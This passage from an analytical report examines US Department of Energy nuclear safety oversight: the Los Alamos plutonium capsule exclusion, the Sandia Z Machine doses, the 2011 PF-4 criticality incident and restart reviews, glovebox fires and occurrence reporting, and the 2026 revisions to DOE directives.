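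Even correct thresholds give little protection to the person at the bench. If the whole Oak Ridge vial had turned into a breathable mist, a person 30 metres away would have inhaled about 180,000 becquerels (disintegrations per second). This estimate multiplies the vial's 7.4 billion becquerels by the dilution factor for that distance and a typical breathing rate of 0.00033 cubic metres a second. A standard dose figure for promethium converts the result to roughly 0.09 rem, which is less than a hundredth of the Category 3 level, but the worker with promethium on the face was much closer than 30 metres.

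### The plutonium capsules at Los Alamos

DOE lets contractors leave sealed sources (radioactive material in closed capsules) out of the sum if the capsules have passed tests such as those for safe transport. The reasoning is that the material can't harm anyone if it can't escape.

Los Alamos used this exclusion for small heater units containing plutonium-238, which staff tested for use in space. The building, SM40, was below Category 3. On 8 May 2024 a worker taking a unit apart after a test found a radioactive, graphite-like powder on a glove. Six days later Triad, the operating contractor, determined that the unit's capsules might no longer qualify as sealed. If they did not, the building held more plutonium than its category allowed.

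A long failure analysis later found that the capsule had not failed. In a letter of 29 July, the Department of Energy (2026) nevertheless criticised the basis for excluding the capsules. Triad had treated them as sealed sources when calculating the inventory, but had left them out of its sealed-source control programme on the grounds that they were not sealed sources. It checked them for leaks when it moved them, but a capsule in long-term storage could have missed the six-monthly leak check. Triad's procedure for responding when an inventory limit was exceeded also did not cover a breached source, so nobody recognised the possible change of category for six days.

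The capsules had passed tests for transport accidents, such as a fuel fire or an impact at traffic speed. In SM40, staff subjected them to launch vibration, vacuum, and extreme heat and cold. DOE concluded that transport accidents did not "reasonably" bound these conditions. Triad had acknowledged the difference in an appendix on testing, but not in the part of its analysis that justified the exclusion.

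Pressure also builds slowly inside the capsules as they age, because plutonium-238 gives off helium as it decays. Triad had not fully worked out the capsules' service life before the incident, and later estimated that they had about 15 more years before the helium might threaten them. The sealed vial at Oak Ridge probably posed a similar problem over a much shorter time. In both cases, people regarded the closed container as a barrier and paid too little attention to the pressure inside it.

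### Checking a change against the safety basis

At facilities in Categories 1 to 3, a contractor has to compare changes with the approved safety basis, in what DOE calls the unreviewed safety question process. Department of Energy's *Unreviewed Safety Question (USQ)* lists four conditions, any one of which means that a change raises such a question:

- It could make an accident or equipment failure in the existing analysis more likely or more harmful.
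- It could create an accident or failure of a different type.
- It could reduce a margin of safety.
- The existing analysis might not bound the situation, or might be inadequate in some other way.

If any of these applies, the contractor needs DOE's approval before going ahead. Otherwise it can approve the change itself. A DOE guide calls this division of authority "a significant element" of the process. DOE does not have to review every new valve, but it still decides on anything outside the limits it approved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a similar rule for power reactors, which covers tests and experiments as well as changes to equipment and procedures (NRC 1999).

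If a contractor discovers that the approved analysis may have been wrong from the start, the federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, requires it to put the facility in a safe condition, notify DOE and evaluate the problem. The contractor must send DOE the evaluation before lifting any restrictions. These duties do not apply to buildings below Category 3, such as SM40.

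A check of this kind might have caught the problem with the Oak Ridge vial, since sealing the container made a new type of accident possible. But the contractor compares the change with the analysis for the whole building, which may already assume a fire or spill far worse than one burst vial. A change can therefore pass the check and still injure the person making it. The rules that DOE cited in the Oak Ridge case concern radiation protection and worker safety, and do not include this check. The check also starts only when someone recognises that something has changed.

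DOE amended the process in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), partly to make it more efficient. DOE's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a more recent effort to attach expiry dates to regulations, leaves out the nuclear safety rules because the federal scheme of financial protection for nuclear accidents depends on them.

### Unplanned doses at Sandia's Z Machine

The staff at Sandia knew about the hazard and had planned for it. Sandia's Z Machine sends enormous pulses of electric current through small targets to create extreme pressures and temperatures. In 2024 its staff ran three experiments with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium, another form of hydrogen, and the reaction releases fast neutrons.

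*Sandia National Laboratories (SNL) Report for December 2024* (Bullen, 2025) records that all three experiments took place under approved work plans. For each one, staff extended the boundary that keeps people away from the neutrons and put dosimeters, which measure radiation, in occupied areas outside it. After the third experiment, on 5 June, those dosimeters showed a possible exposure beyond the boundary. Specialists estimated the doses with every calculation method they had. For each of the 20 locations outside the boundary, most methods gave a potential exposure above the allowable limit.

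DOE announced an investigation that December in its *Notice of Intent to Investigate, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia* (2024). On 16 October 2026, 28 months after the experiment, NNSA issued a preliminary notice of violation under the radiation protection rules. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nuclear Agency Issues Preliminary Notice Over Unplanned Radiation Doses to Lab Workers* (2026) reported that a small group of workers had received unplanned radiation doses.

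A what-if review would probably have added little, because neutrons were already the main concern. The boundary was apparently in the wrong place for the third shot, even though staff had completed two shots in the previous six weeks. The precaution that worked was measuring radiation in places that were safe according to the plan. The measurements could not prevent the doses, but without them the workers might never have learned of their exposure.

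### Can bounding cover a hazard nobody has thought of?

A hazard analysis can sometimes put an upper limit on the harm from an accident that nobody has imagined. A limit based on the total energy or material present holds for any accident that has to draw on them. For example, a wall that can withstand the detonation of all the explosive in a room will hold regardless of what sets the explosive off. Distance can also protect people from hazards that an analysis misses. The workers in Santa Barbara escaped injury from an unforeseen hydrogen hazard because they were in a protected room 31 feet away.

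The containment box in the same experiment shows how bounding can fail. Its pressure rating was also a bound, but the planners had not included the energy that the hydrogen added. An analyst can add up only the energy sources that someone has identified. At Los Alamos, the bound depended on the capsules staying shut, and Triad had not shown that they would stay shut under its own test conditions.

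Pure worst-case analysis would also make much research impossible, since almost any chemical could cause a disaster in some imaginable sequence of events. Planners therefore consider only "credible" accidents. This is reasonable, but it requires them to judge which accidents are credible, and bounding was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary. UT-Battelle's safety summary did not count a ruptured vial as credible, so even a careful calculation based on that summary would have left it out.

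Oak Ridge could have relied less on that judgment by listing changes that always require a new analysis, whether or not the researcher considers them important. Closing a previously open container and introducing a flammable gas would be obvious entries. Such a list would have required a new analysis for both the vial and the hydrogen. It would be less useful for types of change that have never caused an accident, because nobody would have thought to include them. For those, a laboratory has to rely on small quantities, distance and barriers, which can protect people even when nobody knows what might cause an accident.

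## The plutonium facility pause at Los Alamos: readiness reviews before restart

In August 2011, a worker at Los Alamos National Laboratory put eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. This happened in PF-4, the only building where the United States makes and tests the plutonium cores of its nuclear weapons. To protect staff, PF-4 limited the quantity of plutonium in one place and the distance between pieces, and the arrangement of the rods broke both limits. Two years later the laboratory's director stopped most of the building's plutonium work, and restarting it took more than three years.

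### Why the rods had to stay apart

When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei or escape through the surface of the metal. If at least one neutron from each split causes another split, the chain reaction sustains itself and the plutonium is "critical". A small piece is safe because most of its neutrons escape. Two small pieces are also safe if they are far enough apart, since few of the neutrons leaving one will hit the other. Doubling the distance cuts that share to roughly a quarter. Pieces placed side by side exchange many more neutrons and can become critical together even though neither could alone.

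A criticality accident usually produces a burst of radiation rather than a nuclear explosion. Malone (2017), in *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*, counted at least 60 such accidents since the start of the nuclear age, with 21 deaths. Small changes can cause one. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory presentation, a worker there switched on the stirrer in a tank of plutonium solution in 1958 and the tank went critical.

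Standing close increases the danger, because the water in a person's body slows neutrons and reflects them back into the metal. Someone who reaches in to separate the pieces could start the reaction, so the laboratory's procedures told workers to back away and call a criticality specialist.

In 2011, a worker at Los Alamos gathered plutonium rods for a photograph. Broderick and Davis (2011) described the incident in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 19, 2011*, written for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which keeps staff at the site. The worker took the rods from two separate places in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. He also moved a metal bar that was there to enforce the spacing and used it to prop up the rods. After a colleague noticed the problem, the rods were moved back by hand to their original places. The worker was certified to handle plutonium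 but was not authorised to use that glovebox, and the person in charge of it did not know about the photograph.

Accounts of the incident differ on some points. Malone wrote that the rods were on a table and that a senior official let other people in the room keep working, while the Board's staff reported an evacuation. Malone also wrote that a few more rods would have caused a disaster. The Board's staff wrote only that the mass "significantly exceeded posted limits", and such limits include a margin of safety.

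The laboratory retrained everyone who handled plutonium in the building. The new certification included an exam, a practical demonstration and an oral board. Broderick and Davis (2011) considered it more credible than the old one in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011*. But the handlers still depended on specialists to work out the limits.

### The loss of the criticality engineers

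Criticality engineers calculate how much plutonium can safely be in each place, in what shape and at what distance from other material. Nearly all the criticality engineers at Los Alamos quit after the 2011 incident. According to Malone, they were frustrated by sloppy work and by managers they thought cared more about profit than safety. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), citing an NNSA bulletin, reported that the laboratory had one junior qualified criticality engineer left by the time of the 2013 pause. A replacement needs about 18 months of training and can take five years to become proficient.

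Federal oversight of criticality safety had also been thin. In 2006 the Board's chairman was already asking when NNSA would add a full-time criticality engineer to its office at the site (Eggenberger, 2006).

The laboratory recorded 16 breaches of criticality rules in 2011, 15 in 2012, and 15 in the first half of 2013, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4*. Closer inspection may explain some of the increase. In spring 2013, the laboratory paused work in one room after the Board's staff found nuclear material stored there in breach of the rules.

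### The director's pause

On 27 June 2013, director Charles McMillan extended the pause to the whole building. Davis and Verhaagen (2013), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013*, attributed the decision to problems found in recent reviews of procedures and criticality safety. Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, told the Center for Public Integrity that four federal experts had warned her that the laboratory lacked the staff to prevent an accident, and that she had phoned McMillan to recommend an immediate shutdown. He was reluctant at first because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working.

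NNSA pressed for the pause, but the director ordered it. This mattered because, under the DOE order then in force, if a DOE official ordered a shutdown for safety reasons, the facility needed the department's most thorough review before restart. NNSA planned a lighter type of review for the work at PF-4.

The pause covered one building, unlike the laboratory-wide halt of 2004, and staff could still move material to make it safe. During the pause, they walked through each process and compared it with its written procedure. These walk-throughs revealed further breaches, according to *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 12, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013).

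### A restart in stages

McMillan told staff that a pause of less than a year would not significantly affect the laboratory's commitments. But at the end of 2013, an expert panel commissioned by the laboratory found that management had "not yet fully embraced its commitment to criticality safety". In May 2014, the Board's chairman warned NNSA that the laboratory was trying to restart high-risk work before it had the necessary written safety evaluations.

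In September 2014, NNSA sent the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a list of the 14 activities that had restarted and were running with extra precautions. Everything else needed a readiness assessment. NNSA planned to have the contractor's reviewers assess 12 processes and federal reviewers assess the four chemical and waste processes. The Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016) records that NNSA later used federal reviewers more widely.

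| Date | Work | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2014 | Storage, packaging, measurement and some research | Laboratory managers, with federal oversight |
| June–July 2015 | The remaining machining | Federal team |
| November 2015 | The sequence of steps for weapon cores | Federal team |
| February 2016 | Casting and furnaces | Contractor's team |
| July–September 2016 | Purifying plutonium at high temperature | Contractor's team, then federal team |
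| June 2017 | Purifying plutonium in liquids | Still awaiting federal permission |

In 2016 NNSA announced that the building had returned to full operations, according to Exchange Monitor's *PF-4 in Full Operation at LANL*. The announcement was premature because work with liquids had not resumed. The Center for Public Integrity found that the weapon core NNSA presented as evidence of recovery came from a practice run and could not be used in a weapon.

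The laboratory estimated in 2013 that an idle PF-4 cost up to $1.36 million a day in lost productivity. A full year at that rate would total almost $500 million, but the actual total is unknown because work resumed gradually. The laboratory also missed 29 planned tests of ageing weapon cores. It scheduled two in late 2016, but set one up incorrectly and cancelled the other because the safety analysis was unfinished.

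The contractor paid much less than the government did. In 2015 NNSA cited the contractor for violations of "high safety significance" (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015, *DOE Issues Preliminary Notice of Violation to LANS*), but officials dropped a proposed fine of more than $500,000. In 2016 the contractor received $10.7 million of the $14.4 million in profit available for work that included making and testing the cores.

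The shortage of criticality engineers continued after the pause. In early 2017 the laboratory had 10 qualified engineers and needed 27. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2018) still found the programme in breach of DOE and industry standards. In February 2021, under a new contractor, staff again put more material in one place than the limit allowed, according to the Los Alamos Reporter's *Triad Hit by DOE with Preliminary Notice of Violation*.

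### How a readiness review works

The Department of Energy (DOE) first issued its readiness order in response to a 1992 recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The version that governed the Los Alamos restart was DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010). It required an operational readiness review for new facilities and the most serious restarts, and a readiness assessment for the rest. The assessment could be as short as a checklist. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) merged the two types of review but kept the same basic sequence.

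1. Something triggers a review. It may be a new facility, a long shutdown, a substantial modification or a halt that DOE ordered for safety reasons. A routine restart after short maintenance does not need one.

2. Managers write a plan, and the official who will authorise the start approves it. The plan covers a standard list of subjects, such as training, criticality safety, fire protection and emergency drills, and must justify leaving any of them out.

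3. The contractor carries out its own review. Its reviewers need to know the technical field but can't assess work for which they are directly responsible.

4. The contractor declares itself ready. Its managers certify this in a memorandum to DOE, attaching the review and evidence that they have corrected the faults. They may leave only a "manageable list" of open problems, with dates for fixing them.

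5. DOE checks the declaration, then sends a federal team. The team reads documents, interviews staff and watches them demonstrate the work. Members who disagree with the conclusion can add a minority opinion to the report.

6. The team sorts its findings by urgency. The contractor must correct a pre-start finding, such as a missing control, before work begins. A post-start finding concerns a longer-term weakness, and work can begin once there is an approved plan to correct it.

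7. The authorising official decides. For a new or very hazardous facility this is someone senior in DOE, while for a minor restart it may be one of the contractor's own executives.

The 2010 order warned managers not to use these reviews to get ready. A contractor that waits for the federal team to find problems will probably fix only the ones the team finds during its short visit.

### What DOE changed in 2024 and 2026

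DOE replaced the order on 5 August 2026 with *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), as part of a wider revision of its directives.

| | 2010 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories covered | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Who reviews | Contractor, then DOE in the more serious cases | Usually contractor, then DOE; both at once in a few cases | Contractor or DOE |
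| Length of shutdown that triggers a review | 6 months for Category 1 (12 with approval), 12 for Category 2 | 12 months, or up to 18 with approval | 24 months |
| Who authorises a Category 2 restart after a long shutdown | Head of the DOE programme, or a delegate | Head of the DOE programme, or a delegate | Senior contractor official |

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected to a draft of the 2024 version of the order. If DOE was going to allow 18 months without a review, the Board wanted operators to practise without nuclear material after the first 12. DOE replied that sites had sometimes struggled to resume work before their 12 months ran out, and that repeat reviews used up resources "without any benefit to the safety of the facilities". This is a reasonable complaint about a fixed deadline, since a well-maintained building does not suddenly become dangerous after 12 months.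 DOE promised to set criteria for staying ready in a revised technical standard, and delayed the 2024 rules until a year after that standard came out. The 2026 order still refers to the 2010 edition of the standard, so many sites probably never had to adopt the 2024 rules.

Besides setting a longer deadline, the 2026 order does not count an idle facility as shut down if its equipment, procedures, safety controls and staff training are up to date and any gaps are being managed. It also no longer requires a memorandum from the contractor declaring its readiness.

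The biggest change is that some restarts now need only one review instead of two. If a senior contractor official has the authority to approve a restart, the contractor also performs the review. The high-temperature purification work at Los Alamos had been idle for over three years when it came up for restart. Under the 2026 rules, the contractor could have reviewed and approved that restart itself, unless DOE stepped in to direct it. A federal review would still have been required if a DOE official had ordered the original shutdown, so who formally orders a shutdown matters more now than it did in 2013.

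### Restarting a Category 3 facility

Category 3 facilities, where a serious accident would mainly harm people close by, no longer fall under DOE's readiness order. Some still have to hold reviews because, when DOE cancels an order, any requirements already written into a contract stay in force until DOE and the contractor change the contract. A facility that moves up to Category 2 also needs a review before it restarts.

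Other safety rules still apply to Category 3 facilities. The contractor needs an approved safety basis and, under Integrated Safety Management, must meet agreed conditions before work starts. The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026) also still sets a standard for the safety analysis of certain new Category 3 facilities. The contractor can still choose to send in reviewers, but the order no longer requires an independent check that the controls in the safety analysis exist and that the staff can use them.

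DOE did not explain in the order why it left out Category 3. Its 2024 argument about wasted resources concerned the timing and sequence of reviews. The 2024 order had allowed officials to waive the federal review for some Category 3 restarts, depending on their complexity and risk, so DOE may have concluded that the remaining reviews were not worth the resources.

The narrower scope first appeared in the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), which sets rules for its nuclear energy office, and much of the 2026 text matches it. An executive order on reactor testing, quoted in the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025), had directed the department to revise its rules and procedures. DOE may therefore have taken a scope chosen for its nuclear energy office and extended it to all its sites, though this would not explain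 why a small plutonium laboratory does not need a review.

### What the reviewers found, and what it cost

In February 2016, the contractor's review team at Los Alamos listed three pre-start findings for the casting and furnace work, including uneven use of criticality controls and steps that workers could not perform (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2016). That July, the team reviewing high-temperature purification found that the laboratory had not properly assessed or controlled the hazard from chlorine, a toxic gas (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2016).

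The federal team then examined the same purification work and found another fault, this time in the step of placing a tube above molten plutonium. Verhaagen and Plaue (2016) explained in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 9, 2016* that the criticality analysis treated a mistake in this step as unlikely, but the written procedure was too loose to justify that. Engineers normally try to ensure that a criticality accident would take at least two unlikely failures. If one of them is to be expected, only one real barrier remains. The fault therefore affected safety as well as paperwork, even though the remedy was a stricter procedure.

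These few reviews at one troubled building don't show how often reviewers find serious problems elsewhere. Reviewers also see a facility when its staff are prepared for them. In June 2016, with much of PF-4 running again, some alarms failed during a criticality drill. Days later, workers mopped up a plutonium spill with cheesecloth, which DOE had banned for this purpose because it can catch fire. The reviews also couldn't fix the shortage of engineers.

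The two federal visits in 2015 lasted only ten days each, and the 2026 order allows three weeks for a typical DOE review, including the report. Preparing for a review takes much longer, and there is no good figure for the staff time. But the laboratory would have had to rewrite its procedures and criticality evaluations anyway, and it had very few people qualified to do the evaluations. That work probably accounts for much more of the three-year delay than the reviews do.

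## The glovebox fires at Los Alamos: occurrence reporting and learning from accidents

On 15 June 2026, resin caught fire in a glovebox in PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos. The fire injured nobody and spread no contamination. Resident inspectors from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) counted it as the fourth preventable glovebox fire in the building since January 2023. Laboratory staff knew about each earlier fire, so the series is a good test of how well a DOE site learns from accidents.

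### Four fires in three and a half years

The workers were testing a heat treatment for a resin used to recover americium, a radioactive metal. The resin in the test had no nuclear material on it. They had a permit to leave the furnace unattended, so they programmed its temperatures and left the room. According to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), they returned and noticed an odd smell, then saw smoke and flames. They shut down the furnace and set off an alarm that also closes dampers along the line of gloveboxes. The fire went out by itself. Nobody knew at first why the resin had ignited, since the programmed temperatures should have been well below its ignition point.

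Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) used the inspectors' weekly reports to describe the earlier fires. On 9 January 2023, a disc of grit paper ignited as workers moved it between gloveboxes, and nobody told the fire department. The same day, other workers saw sparks while pouring old material from a can into a tray. That November, there was a flash and a fire as workers pulverised old material, though it is unclear whether this material was similar to the material poured in January. In March 2025, a saw blade sparked and caught fire while workers were cutting samples.

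Something different burned in each of the four fires, but the inspectors found a common problem in how people had planned the work. In DNFSB's next activity report (2026), they wrote that none of the four activities had received an adequate fire hazard evaluation from a specialist. In three cases, including the latest, the work had changed in a way that added fire hazards, and nobody had evaluated the change. The people who planned the Oak Ridge work in which a vial burst made the same mistake.

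The evaluations mattered more than usual in PF-4 because most of its gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression that DOE standards specify. Around 2017, managers approved an alternative in which specialists would evaluate the fire hazards in detail and the laboratory would build their recommendations into its gloveboxes and procedures. If an operation in one of these gloveboxes changed and nobody evaluated it again, it had neither automatic suppression nor an evaluation that matched the work.

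Fire is hard to fight safely in a plutonium building because water can help start a chain reaction. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024) described a plan to limit fires in certain gloveboxes, so that a fire would not set off the building's sprinklers and let water into a damaged box. Many gloveboxes had no criticality evaluation that accounted for flooding. The flooding risk is a reason to be careful with sprinklers and to put out a glovebox fire before it can trigger them.

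In March, three months before the June fire, DNFSB (2026) recorded that NNSA's field office had refused to concur with a recent glovebox fire evaluation, partly because the evaluation identified and analysed the hazards inadequately. The evaluation may have been unrelated to the furnace, but federal staff at the site already knew that the laboratory's substitute for suppression had weaknesses.

### What counted as an occurrence

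DOE's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017) set the department's general rules on reporting accidents at the time of all four fires. It had 70 reporting criteria in ten groups, including injuries, contamination, failed safety equipment, transport and damage to nuclear weapons. One criterion covered anything a manager considered significant. The contractor had two hours after discovering an event to decide which criteria it met and assign it a level.

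| | High | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Unexpected contact with a live electrical circuit | A broken arm | A near miss |
| First notice to DOE | Within 2 hours of assigning the level | Within 2 hours | By the end of the next business day |
| Written report | 2 business days, then a final report within 60 days | 10 business days | 10 business days |
| Causes and corrective actions | Must appear in the final report | Left to local procedures | Left to local procedures |

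The contractor entered its reports in a shared database, the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System, and final reports without sensitive information were publicly available online. Informational reports could stay in a site's own system if the responsible DOE office allowed it. DOE's representative at the facility had 14 days to approve or reject the final version of a High report. The representative judged whether the report complied with the order, which is an easier test than whether the correction would work.

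The order graded criticality problems by how close they came to an accident, but it graded fires mostly by how they turned out. A lapse that left only one documented control between the workers and a chain reaction was High, even if nothing happened. A fire inside a glovebox was normally High too, but it could be Informational if it went out by itself within ten minutes and did not disrupt the building for more than four hours. The burning disc in January 2023 may well have qualified as Informational. It would be hard to show that the resin fire went out within ten minutes, because nobody was in the room when it started. If DOE had graded fires by the protection that remained, as it did criticality problems, a small fire in a glovebox with no suppression and no current evaluation would have been a serious event.

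A High report also had to include an "extent of condition" review, a check for the same fault elsewhere, but only if the contractor had done one. Such a review was probably the most useful step the laboratory could have taken after the first fire. The laboratory would have checked which other glovebox operations had changed since a fire specialist last looked at them. A stricter rule for grit paper would not have addressed the saw or the furnace.

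An earlier version of the order, quoted in EFCOG's *Categorizing Recurring Events and Conditions*, required sites to analyze trends periodically to identify recurring occurrences. The 2017 version dropped that requirement, although managers still had to consider the wider implications of each event.

DOE runs a separate programme for sharing lessons between sites. Under the latest version of its order, DOE (2026) requires each contractor to appoint a coordinator and to submit a lesson to a shared database if it is relevant elsewhere and could prevent an accident, improve performance or save money. Headquarters can also issue alerts. The most serious kind comes from the Deputy Secretary and requires a formal response confirming what each part of the department has done. Contractors only have to screen the less serious kinds and consider using them. The programme therefore spreads information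 fairly well but gives much weaker assurance that anyone changes how they work.

### What 4,000 reports can show

DOE sites filed 4,027 occurrence reports in the four fiscal years to September 2025, according to DOE's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026). Of these, 369, or about 9 percent, were classed as High. Seventy-two reports were filed under the fire criteria. The three PF-4 fires from those years could have made up at most a small part of those 72, so someone who was only counting fires would have had little reason to notice them.

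The database held 288 near misses and 579 reports of injuries and harmful exposures. Near misses normally far outnumber injuries, and the injury criteria here covered only fairly serious cases, such as broken bones and long hospital stays. The near-miss count was low partly because DOE defined a near miss narrowly, as an event in which luck rather than a barrier prevented a reportable injury. If a shield stopped flying glass, the event did not count, even though it revealed a hazard. DOE also acknowledged that many Informational events probably stayed in local systems, and the number of events that were never recorded anywhere is unknown.

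The yearly totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. They rose from 947 in 2022 to 1,104 in 2023, partly because one site reported a cluster of faults in its fire protection. Between 2024 and 2025 they fell by 13 percent, from 1,059 to 917. Nearly all of the drop was in Low reports, which fell by 138, while High reports rose slightly. Better-maintained equipment could explain this, since reports of degraded safety equipment fell by 84. But a similar pattern would appear if people had become reluctant to report small problems, because serious accidents are harder to leave out. DOE warned its managers that the counts alone could not explain why events happened.

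### Penalties, fees and protected reporting

A contractor sends its occurrence reports to the department that grades it, sets part of its fee and can fine it. The facility manager who writes a report may be describing their own mistake. The Board's reviewers had already raised this problem in their 2005 report on ISM.

Suppose that reporting a small fire costs a contractor $20,000 in staff time and lost fee, and that DOE would discover one in ten unreported fires. The penalty for hiding a fire would then have to exceed about $200,000 for reporting to be cheaper. Raising the penalty for the fire itself would discourage reporting, because it would also raise the cost of reporting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping and reporting* requires contractors to record injuries accurately and forbids them to conceal or destroy information about breaches. This helps deter managers from burying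 reports, but it does little to get workers to report a spark they think is trivial.

Protected reporting instead tries to make it less risky to report a mistake. In US aviation, pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. DOE could protect reports of near misses and small breaches in the same way, and exclude them when it calculates the contractor's fee.

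The case for protecting near-miss reports is strong, because DOE loses little by giving up penalties on events that it would rarely hear about otherwise. However, a contractor could report problems it never meant to fix just to gain immunity, so the protection would have to cover only the act of reporting and still let DOE order the contractor to correct the hazard. Anonymity is also difficult in a laboratory where only three people work in the room.

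It would probably not have prevented the later fires in PF-4, though, because by then the laboratory, the field office and the Board's inspectors all had enough information to act. The laboratory needed a rule that no glovebox operation could change until a fire specialist had reviewed the change, and someone to check that people followed the rule.

### The removal of the reporting order in August 2026

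On 18 August 2026, DOE removed the occurrence-reporting order and a broader order on environment, safety and health reporting from its contract for Fermilab, as part of a wider revision of its directives. The contract's list of directives shows no successor to either. The list still includes the order on accident investigations, so DOE could investigate a serious accident there, but that order does not provide for collecting reports of small events.

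Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that oversee DOE's budget, wrote in a letter dated 20 November that the changes "eliminate standardized occurrence and injury reporting" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked the department's acting inspector general to examine whether DOE had analysed the risks beforehand, and whether losing standard data would make it harder to detect problems early, such as worker exposures.

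The Fermilab list supports their claim for one laboratory. Other laboratories' contracts may still contain the order, so reporting may not have stopped everywhere. Under the lessons-learned order that DOE approved on 5 August, headquarters is still expected to analyse occurrence reports and issue daily summaries of them. Either DOE expects contractors to keep writing reports in some form, or it did not coordinate the two changes.

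Some other reporting continues. In November, DOE published its annual figures on radiation doses, summarised in Occupational Health & Safety's *Collective Radiation Dose Rises Across DOE Operations* (2026). One person at Los Alamos received 3.99 rem after a release during the replacement of a glovebox window. That was below the legal limit of 5 rem but almost twice DOE's administrative level. The figures cover the year to September 2025, so they don't show what sites have reported since the change.

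The worker safety rule may not fill the gap either. As of February 2026, it required contractors to report injuries in line with DOE's reporting directives, which gives little guidance if those directives no longer exist. DOE was also proposing to remove several sections of the rule, according to AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026).

DOE has one narrower replacement, *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025), which covers only the facilities of a single DOE office. PF-4 is not one of them. The replacement has seven groups of events instead of ten, and leaves out near misses and the catch-all for managers' concerns. Its fire criterion is stricter than the old one, with no exception for a glovebox fire that soon goes out. But its criticality group covers only actual criticality accidents. If workers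 at one of these facilities lined up plutonium rods for a photograph, as at Los Alamos in 2011, the contractor would have to report it only if it met some other criterion, such as a breach of the facility's technical safety requirements. As with the readiness order, DOE may model a new department-wide version on this office's.

DOE defended the revision as a whole in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026). It argued that outdated and duplicative requirements took scientists' time away from research and promised to maintain "rigorous safety and security standards", but did not mention occurrence reporting. Berkeley Lab assured its staff that DOE was applying requirements "in a smarter, more effective way".

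DOE could have made a better argument by citing PF-4, where years of reporting did not stop the fires. That history would justify fewer reports with more analysis of each, but not giving up common categories, because without them it is hard to tell whether a fault at one site has already appeared at another.

The Board's inspectors connected the fires in PF-4, and their position has weakened too. NNSA has cut the Board off from the regular call on which NNSA sites share safety lessons, as DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July. The Board also indicated that month that it was pausing publication of the weekly reports that had made the fires public. Its staff were still writing reports in September, when they described two near misses in August at DOE's underground waste site in New Mexico, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

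## The 2026 rewriting of DOE's orders: laboratory self-assessment and outside checks

In August 2026, DOE revised or cancelled at least 50 of the directives that bind its laboratories. Several of the changes let contractors check and approve more of their own work, so DOE will depend more on what they report about themselves. That month, federal auditors found that DOE's cleanup office had not defined what makes a contractor's self-assessment effective.

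### Who checks a DOE contractor

A contractor's staff know far more about a site than DOE's do, partly because there are so many more of them. DOE's cleanup office had 856 employees in September 2025, while its contractors had more than 25,000, according to *DOE Contracting* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The contractor is therefore the first to check its own work, through what DOE calls a contractor assurance system. Under DOE's *Implementation of Department of Energy Oversight Policy* (2011), the system must have six parts:

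- self-assessments that cover the activities with the worst possible consequences
- a system for recording problems, rating their significance and tracking the corrections
- a way to check that the assurance system itself works, which may include outside audits
- prompt communication with DOE's contracting officer, with electronic access to the data
- feedback from workers, for example through hotlines, and lessons from past work
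- measures and targets that allow comparison with other contractors, industry and research institutions

It matters that the contractor rates its own problems, because a lower rating means less work and less attention from DOE. If the contractor rates a problem as highly significant, it has to analyse the causes, correct them and later check that the correction worked.

DOE also has its own staff at the sites who watch work, sit in on the contractor's meetings and carry out assessments. Headquarters mainly checks that the site offices do this well. Contractors keep working when a lapse in funding sends federal employees home, so DNFSB (2026) advised DOE to keep enough site staff on duty in any future shutdown.

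DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments is separate from the offices that manage the sites and write safety policy. In 2024 it examined how contractors at nine sites had handled a sample of about 4,000 problems, and found that they had mismanaged a quarter of them. Four contractors had filed hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as suggestions or optional improvements, and as a result corrected them late or not at all.

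The Board also advises DOE from outside the department. DOE can withhold part of a contractor's fee for poor safety, or fine it for breaking the nuclear and worker safety rules. Contractors report such breaches themselves to a DOE tracking system, so even the fines depend partly on their candour.

### The bargain in the 2016 policy

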